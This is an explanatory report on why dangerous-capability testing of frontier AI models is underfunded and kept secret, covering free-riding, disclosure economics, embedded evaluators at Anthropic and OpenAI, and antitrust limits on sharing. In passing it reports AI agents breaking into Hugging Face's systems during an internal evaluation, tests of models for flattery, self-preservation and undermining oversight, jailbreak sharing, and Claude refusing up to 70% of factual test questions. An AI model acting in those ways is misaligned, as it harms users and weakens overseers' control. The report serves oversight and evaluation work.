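In one illustration, danger rises by one point per period and the threshold is 5. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive set detects that danger has crossed the threshold after half a period on average, and the weaker set after 1.5 periods. Both do fairly well because the tests cover the whole scale evenly. The weaker set has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

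The picture changes if evaluators run out of money for harder tests. Bova and colleagues next let sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6. The better tests still miss the crossing only about 10% of the time, since they are likely to detect it between 5 and 6. The weaker ones now miss it 40% of the time. The published results imply that the weaker set has a sensitivity of 0.5 below level 6, so

S = 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9

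and exp(−0.9) is about 0.41. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. An excellent set of tests for moderate danger is then almost no help.

To apply this to the five developers, suppose that spending $20 million gives a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level and that sensitivity rises in proportion to spending. The tests would then miss a model one point past the threshold 61% of the time at $20 million, 8% of the time at $100 million, and almost never at $500 million. These figures depend on an invented link between spending and sensitivity, but they show why the first increases in spending could matter so much.

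Competition between developers can make the shortage worse over time. In another simulation by Bova and colleagues, developers invest heavily in new tests at first, then cut back as models become more capable and an early release becomes more valuable. The early tests keep working for a while, and the estimate of danger becomes more accurate. Then models become too capable for those tests, and the estimate falls far behind the actual danger just after models pass the danger threshold. A government that had watched the estimates improve would have little warning of this.

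Bova and colleagues chose the numbers only for illustration. They considered applying the model to tests by two third-party evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, but found it hard to infer real sensitivity rates from the published results. They note that METR tested OpenAI's o1 before release with far fewer resources than METR calls conservative in its own example protocol. The testing fell short of the evaluator's own standard, but we can't infer from this how much danger the tests could have missed.

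### Product knowledge and reputation

Developers have good selfish reasons to test their own models. A company that knows what its model can do can sell it more confidently, fix faults before customers find them and avoid a scandal. These benefits give it much less reason to spend money on methods that competitors could also use.

Suppose that, besides its benefit from shared methods, each developer gets a benefit worth 50·ln(s) million dollars from spending s million dollars on testing its own model. Each will spend $50 million on this without any outside pressure. Together the five now spend $270 million on evaluation, but only $20 million of it goes to shared methods, which free-riding leaves as underfunded as before.

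A probably also spends too little on testing its own model, because outsiders benefit from that too. If their benefit is 150·ln(s), the best amount is $200 million and A spends a quarter of it. A captures more of the value of testing its own model (α is higher), so this shortfall is much smaller than the one for shared methods, where the developers spend a twenty-fifth of the best amount.

The two kinds of spending overlap somewhat. A may build a biology test for its own model and later publish it, so the other four benefit from work A did for itself. But a test that works inside one company usually needs more work before others can use it. Somebody has to remove the ties to A's internal software, explain how to grade the answers and keep the test up to date. That extra work mainly benefits others, so free-riding applies to it in full. A may also have commercial reasons not to publish the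 test at all.

According to Esposito and Zhang, organisations that rely on private testing instead of shared tests can spend heavily on red teaming, human review and monitoring after release, but each solves much the same problem alone, and the work doesn't build up a common stock of methods. High total spending on evaluation could therefore result from a shortage of shared methods.

Reputation gives developers a reason to contribute publicly, but it rewards some tests more than others. Bova and colleagues warn that companies competing on how safe their systems appear may favour tests of risks that fall as models become more capable. A company can advertise that its model has become better at refusing dangerous requests, but it gains less from a better way of showing that the same model, without its safeguards, could help someone make a pathogen.

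Developers do sometimes pay for shared work, as when they supported the laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum. Even the simple free-rider model predicts $20 million of spending, and Harrison and Hirshleifer note that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Andreoni (1988) found in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* that if people gave to charity only because they valued the public good, the fraction who gave would shrink towards zero as the economy grew. Actual giving doesn't follow this pattern, so Andreoni concluded that a realistic model must include other motives. Developers may also have other motives, such as gaining goodwill with regulators or recruiting researchers who care about safety.

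None of this establishes how large the shortfall is. Bova and colleagues wrote in 2024 that dangerous capability testing was receiving very little investment compared with the budgets for more powerful models, but they didn't give a figure there. Measuring the shortfall would require knowing how much each developer spends on testing its own models, how much it spends on reusable methods, and which of those methods it lets others use. An overall safety budget wouldn't provide these details. It would also require an estimate of what the methods are worth to everyone else, which is probably harder to get than the spending figures.

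### A developer large enough to pay for everyone

The five developers might escape the problem if one of them had much more at stake than the rest. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) is the classic account of when groups provide something that all their members want. According to Wikisum's *Olson*, a set of student notes on the book, Olson calls a group "privileged" if it has members who would gain more from the good than it would cost them to provide it alone.

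This works best for all-or-nothing goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of two people who each value a radio station at 100 when it costs 150. Together they would gain 50, but neither will pay for it alone. If one of them valued it at 160, that person would pay for it and the other would listen for free.

A developer can justify spending $2 million on a biology method if it expects to gain more than that. A trial that needs a laboratory, paid volunteers and months of staff time is much more likely to cost more than any one developer would gain. Olson's argument therefore gives some reason to expect developers to build cheap methods and leave expensive ones to pooled or outside funding. The laboratory trial had several funders, which fits that pattern, but one case is weak evidence.

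When developers can choose how good a method to build, a large member helps less. Suppose A's benefit is 60·ln(G) and the other four still have 20·ln(G) each. A spends $60 million. Another dollar would then be worth only 33 cents to each of the others, so they contribute nothing. A therefore pays for everything, and total spending triples. But the best total is now $140 million for the five together and $540 million once outsiders' benefit is counted. A spends only a ninth of the $540 million because it receives a ninth of the total benefit, and it would need to receive half the benefit to spend even half the ideal amount.

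A may not pay even this much if it can commit early. Varian shows that when contributors move one after another, and their efforts add up, the total is never higher than when they choose at the same time, and may be lower. If A's benefit is 24·ln(G), slightly more than the others', and all choose at once, A spends $24 million and the rest nothing. If A can first announce a final budget of zero, the others will spend $20 million between them, and A's net gain rises from $52.3 million to $71.9 million. With these benefit curves, A prefers to pay only if its stake is more than about 2.7 times as large as each of the others'. The announcement has to be believable, because if the others expect A to give in later, they will wait too.

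The developer with the most to gain from an evaluation may also not be the best organization to do the work. Varian points out that when contributors' efforts add up, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays, even if another could do the work more cheaply. A specialist non-profit might build a better virology test than developer A for half the price, but if it gains little from the result, it has no reason to start without outside money.

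Relying on one company is also risky because, as Esposito and Zhang show, developers have more incentive to influence test design as more depends on the scores. A developer that pays for the common test can do this without falsifying anything, by deciding which capabilities to include, which failures to leave out and when to retire an unfavourable question. The other four may save money but end up with a standard that makes A's model look safer than theirs.

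### Tests that companies build as benchmarks

AI developers and their customers want to know how capable models are, so the market supplies some dangerous capability tests on its own. A test of whether a model can find software flaws is useful to a security company as well as to a government worried about cyberattacks. Drug companies want to know how well a model answers questions about laboratory procedures. An AI developer may be happy to publish a high score on virology questions, like the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

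Some kinds of evaluation may therefore be less short of money than others. In the five-developer example, if commercial interest raised each developer's benefit from a cyber test from 20·ln(G) to 60·ln(G), spending on that test would triple to $60 million without a subsidy. Outside funders would do better to spend their money elsewhere.

But commercial benchmarks measure performance in normal use, which is what customers care about, while danger tests measure the most that a determined attacker could extract from a model. Few customers would pay for a trial of whether novices can produce a virus with a chatbot's help. A public ranking also encourages developers to raise their scores, which is much less helpful when the benchmark measures the ability to exploit software than when it measures the ability to fix it.

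Commercial benchmarks also have to stay near the level of the best models to separate one product from another. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, evaluators who spend limited resources only on testing for dangers close to the current frontier fall further behind the true level of danger over time. Bova and colleagues recommend spending part of the budget on tests for more severe dangers before models reach them. Today's models would all fail such tests, so a developer would have no winning score to advertise.

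## Why do developers keep evaluation methods and results secret?

Developer A may keep its biology evaluation secret because publishing the method or the result could help competitors or attackers, cause legal trouble, or put customers off.

### Four motives for secrecy

Developers openly say they worry about competitors. From August to October 2026, a team from the evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI systems take over the work of building better ones, progress could outrun people's ability to oversee it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers".

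Competitors can use a result to learn that an approach works before spending anything to try it. An elicitation technique may be even more valuable to them, because they could use it to improve their own products.

Cotra (2026) gives some support to this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. But Cotra sees this as a reason to publish more. Researchers at AI companies already read their competitors' safety documents to learn how to train and monitor models, but the documents rarely contain enough detail to help much. A's secrecy therefore protects its lead but also stops B from copying A's safety work.

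Some details would help attackers, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for secrecy, alongside commercial sensitivity. In an example from Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and publishing the test would give them to attackers for free, but a developer could still publish its model's score.

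The evidence that developers fear lawsuits and regulation is less direct, since a company has little to gain from admitting it. A written finding that a model is dangerous shows that the company knew, which could help someone suing it. The finding may also oblige the company to act under its own safety policy. Anthropic can require METR to remove material covered by attorney-client privilege, which suggests that legal exposure matters.

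Fear of legal consequences may also explain a difference between two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The firmer public wording could also be ordinary simplification,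 and Anthropic chose to show METR the private version, which a company determined to hide the difference would not have done.

The last motive is to protect sales. A business customer may avoid a model that an evaluator has called dangerous, especially if a competitor has published nothing about its own. According to the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The restriction suggests that at least one party expected pressure to withhold unfavourable findings.

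Developers sometimes allow criticism to be published. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Anthropic also had the right to veto a later METR review of the risk that its models would act against their developer's intentions, but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. These cases suggest that developers don't suppress everything that embarrasses them, but they don't show what a developer would do with a finding that could stop a launch.

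Hiding the details of an attack serves the public, but hiding a danger to avoid a lawsuit or a lost sale does not, because the people who might sue or buy elsewhere are among those who most need to know about it. Keeping secrets from competitors may also serve the public by slowing a race, if the secret is a way to make models more capable. If the secret is a better way to monitor models, keeping it leaves everyone less protected.

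Readers can't tell from a redacted paragraph alone which motive led the developer to redact it. One way to find out is to ask whether the developer would show the paragraph to someone who is neither a competitor nor an attacker. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused because publication could speed up other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that although this was a reason not to publish the material, it didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. A confidential copy could leak, but it would help competitors far less than publication would.

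### Why silence doesn't give bad results away

According to a well-known economic argument, this kind of secrecy should collapse without regulation. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know the quality of their product when buyers do not. The sellers can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check whatever the sellers disclose.

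Suppose a test gives each model a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and all four grades are equally common. Customers would pay $10 million for a grade 1 model, $20 million for grade 2, $30 million for grade 3 and $40 million for grade 4. If every developer stays silent, customers pay the average, $25 million. Developers of grade 3 and 4 models can earn more by disclosing their grades. Customers then realise that a silent developer's model must be grade 1 or 2, and they lower their offer.

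| Grades still silent | What customers pay a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $25 million | Grades 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | $15 million | Grade 2 |
| 1 only | $10 million | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. Every developer except the worst discloses, and customers correctly infer that the one that doesn't is grade 1. If AI worked this way, nobody would need to force developers to publish their results. But the argument depends on several conditions that dangerous capability evaluations often fail to meet.

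One condition is that outsiders can verify the result. If a grade 1 developer could claim grade 4 without anyone finding out, customers would ignore all such claims and pay everyone $25 million. The honest grade 4 developer would then gain nothing by disclosing. Real developers can cause the same problem without lying, because they choose the test, how hard to push the model and how to describe the outcome. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR could check the report against non-public material that ordinary customers don't have.

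The audience must also know that the developer ran the test. Dye explored what happens without this condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half the developers at each grade have never tested their model and can't prove that they haven't. Grades 3 and 4 still disclose if they have a result. A silent developer may now be untested, with an average value of $25 million, or may be hiding a grade of 1 or 2, with an average value of $15 million. Customers therefore pay

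(0.5 × 25 + 0.25 × 15) / 0.75 ≈ $21.7 million

A developer whose model gets grade 2 would earn only $20 million by disclosing the result, so it stays silent. A developer whose model gets grade 1 benefits even more from silence, earning more than twice what its model is worth to customers.

Confidentiality agreements can create this kind of doubt. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing, and had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential. Under such a contract, a tester could find something alarming and the public might never learn that the testing had taken place. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several testers' reports. It deserves some credit for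 publishing the extracts.

Unravelling also requires disclosure to be free, or at least cheap. Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that a cost of disclosure can keep middling results secret as well as bad ones. Suppose every developer in the example has tested, but publishing a result gives competitors information worth $12 million to the developer. If all developers start out silent, a grade 4 developer gains by disclosing, because it nets $28 million instead of $25 million. Customers then pay silent developers $20 million. A grade 3 developer would net only $18 million by disclosing, so unravelling stops with three of the four grades still secret. If customers had assumed from the start that silence meant grade 1 or 2, they would have offered silent developers $15 million, and grade 3 would have disclosed too. More suspicious customers can therefore bring about more disclosure,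 even when disclosure is expensive.

The four grades don't account for the fact that a biology or cyber test result can appeal to one audience and worry another. For example, a virology score that attracts a drug company may worry a health ministry. A developer can therefore publish the score as an achievement without disclosing what a novice could do with the model.

### The limits on outside testers

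Outsiders could weaken the developers' hold on this information by testing the models themselves, but before release they need the developer's permission. Some testers told Axios that developers now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model. The testers often had to share a single connection with other testing teams, and developers capped their usage, so they reached the limit before they could finish a large evaluation.

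Suppose a connection to a model allows 1,000 attempts at a task per day, shared equally by five teams. Each team can make 4,200 attempts in three weeks but only 800 in four days. If the model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, a team has a 98.5% chance of seeing it in three weeks and a 55% chance in four days. If neither test found anything dangerous, the public would learn much less from the shorter one, although the two reports could look very similar.

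Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers have to "stay on their good side." Chan thinks the short testing periods and limited connections result from that dependence. Secrecy is one cause, but developers are also hurrying to release models, and computing power is expensive. Still, an evaluator with a legal right of access could complain about a four-day test without worrying about being invited to the next one. Axios did not report how many tests were affected, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

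Developers can give outsiders much more when they want to. For GPT-5, OpenAI let biology and cybersecurity testers use versions of the model with and without its safeguards, and let several organisations see the model's written reasoning. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to find the most harm a malicious user could do with them. Few outside organisations had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed them its methods and results over several weeks and asked for criticism. It then changed the final procedure and recorded which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others. Reviewing an experiment is weaker than running one, but here it probably taught the outsiders more than a few days of capped access would have.

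Testing the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during an internal evaluation, so a test of the final model just before release could not have prevented it. To assess this kind of risk, outsiders need to talk to a developer's staff and see how it trains and monitors its models.

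Conversations with staff became contentious in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

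Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company invited, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly when it dislikes what the evaluator is learning. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI is right about the breach, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

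OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General. METR is not a government agency, so that right doesn't cover an employee who takes a concern there.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can publish a conclusion based on evidence that the public can't see. If this works, the public learns how dangerous a model is without competitors learning how the developer built it. Whether it works depends heavily on the terms that the evaluator and the developer agree on.

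Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company equipment and office space. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the main publication terms. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted content.

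METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks later, gave the company more power than that, letting it redact any non-public information, according to METR. The work had started in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues gave Anthropic even more control, including the veto it chose not to use. The written terms have moved steadily in METR's favour, but the narrowest redaction rules have the shortest record because they are the newest.

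The assessment shows what an embedded team can achieve under fairly restrictive terms. The team did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's public report, and they can't check most of the reasoning because of the redactions. METR helped readers by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

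In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. They have published more detailed terms than many evaluators do:

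| | METR at Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
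| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in preset categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess | A final report, covering released models only |
| Right to comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

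In one of the other two pilots at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see saved versions of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records. In the other, Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

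The right to comment on redactions may be the most valuable term in these agreements. In the four-grade example, a developer with a grade 2 result stayed silent because customers thought it might never have run a test. If an embedded evaluator can announce that a test took place and that the developer withheld the result, customers will offer a silent developer $15 million instead of $21.7 million. The developer then does better by disclosing its grade and getting $20 million. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

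OpenAI's terms could still keep important findings from the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but undocumented problems that employees know about are also the hardest for Apollo to establish independently.

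The more serious restriction is on internal models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. If some of the worst risks arise from internal use, as Apollo argues, the restriction hides results about the models for which embedded evaluation should be most useful. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them. Transluce can also appeal to that committee over access or redactions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

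Transluce says its access is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to start such a conversation after the October dismissals.

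OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, one of the company's safety leads, described the access as deep and said it covers some of OpenAI researchers' most sensitive tools. The narrow scope also has some advantages, because a team with six weeks and a defined question may produce a clearer answer than one that can look at everything. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

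Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even under the Anthropic arrangement, METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority applies just as much to OpenAI. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to renew the agreement or offer a narrower question next time. This would hurt its reputation somewhat, particularly after a public promise, but it could still choose that over a damaging report.

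Cotra objects to evaluators publishing a judgement without the evidence behind it. Without it, other scientists can't tell whether the evaluator did good work, and a developer can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. But if competitors see only that METR judged the risk to be low, they can't copy the safeguards that made it low. When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

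The OpenAI pilots also leave out much of dangerous capability evaluation. They focus on how models behave during training and internal use and on whether the company would notice misbehaviour. None of them is meant to measure whether a novice could use a model to make a virus. Anthropic's list of evaluators comes closer to covering this because it includes SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test.

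## What do developers share with each other, and does competition law stop them sharing more?

A developer that withholds a finding from the public can still share it with competitors in confidence. Six developers signed an agreement to do this through the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

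### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can exchange three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and tampered training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into models and how
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

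Dangerous capability findings count as capabilities of concern. If a member learns that its new model could guide a novice through growing a virus, it can tell the other five, but sharing is voluntary. The agreement doesn't cover anyone outside the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information of all these kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either a student or an attacker might ask. These datasets are the most direct evidence that competitors share evaluation methods.

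Outsiders can't tell how much sharing this amounts to. The Forum published no count of reports, named no contributors, and gave no example of a company that changed a model or delayed a release because of something it learned. One member could have supplied nearly everything. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but knowing how many reports members exchanged would barely help an attacker.

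The shared information is a club good. As an invented example, suppose each of the six members spends $1 million a year looking for jailbreaks and finds ten, with no overlap, and each jailbreak works on every member's models. Each member can fix ten working alone, or 60 for the same money if they all share. A seventh developer would raise the total to 70, and admitting it would cost the others almost nothing.

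The Forum has a security reason to stay small, since each additional recipient could leak a jailbreak. But if six companies block a jailbreak, an attacker can still try it on the models of a seventh company that was never told about it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum's members don't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

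### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models to allow the tests, and both published their results that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful. Each company learned something about its own models that its usual tests might have missed.

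The exercise is only a partial precedent for sharing dangerous capability evaluations. Most of the tests measured what models tend to do, and they covered only models the public could already use. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. They also had the usual commercial reasons for secrecy. Both companies called the exercise a pilot. In describing the collaboration still taking place in mid-2026, Just Security pointed only to the Forum and mentioned no second round.

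### What antitrust law forbids

An article in Just Security argues that fear of US competition (antitrust) law is a central reason why developers don't work together more on safety. Its writers have a stake in the question because they developed a legislative proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject and supports the bill.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

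If developers A and B agree to charge the same price, they break the law even if they spend the extra profit on safety. If they build a biology test together, a court would apply the rule of reason and probably accept the joint project, since it saves money and leaves them free to compete. An agreement to hold back their next models until they have better safeguards is much riskier. Felstead thinks a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, one of the main things the Sherman Act exists to prevent.

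Good intentions may not make such an agreement lawful, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents courts from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety.

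Companies used to have more official guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but an answer often takes months, which is too slow for a developer that has discovered a jailbreak and wants to warn its competitors within a day.

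They can also notify the government of a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The Act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, but Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. According to Just Security, formal contracts are unsuitable for quick exchanges between researchers. The slowness of these routes is a serious problem for urgent warnings but a much smaller one for shared evaluation methods, since designing a good biology evaluation takes months anyway.

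The best evidence that competition law limits what developers discuss is Meserole's testimony to Congress about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that the Forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Countering it might require several companies to cut off the same customers, which could look like a boycott. In written testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, so an antitrust exemption might not remove every legal concern.

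Meserole's example is about protecting models from copying. The Forum's agreement already allows members to discuss dangerous capabilities, and the quoted testimony doesn't suggest that antitrust law had stopped them.

### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption for AI security work, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

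- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
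- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks, including software, data and staff. The bill lists evaluating and testing among the permitted purposes, so A could send B its virology test and an engineer to help run it. Both would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, which means only an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose. B would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received.

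The exemption is a defence, so a customer could still sue, and A and B would then have to prove in court that they had met the conditions. This may be difficult for tests with commercial value. If A also advertises its model's score on a shared cyber test, a plaintiff could argue that safety wasn't the exclusive purpose.

Developers could also agree to delay or limit a model's release, training or use. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for approval, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. The protection also covers agreements that limit "testing, or evaluation". It could help developers postpone a hazardous cyber test until they had a more secure place to run it, but they might also cite it to defend an agreement to test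 less.

| What developers do together | Likely position today | Position under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks or evaluation methods | Probably lawful under the rule of reason | Protected if the exclusive purpose is to address a listed risk |
| Exchange findings about unreleased models | Less certain, because findings can reveal commercial plans | Protected on the same condition |
| Delay a release | High legal risk | Protected on the same condition, after notice to the Justice Department |
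| Fix prices | Illegal per se | Still illegal |

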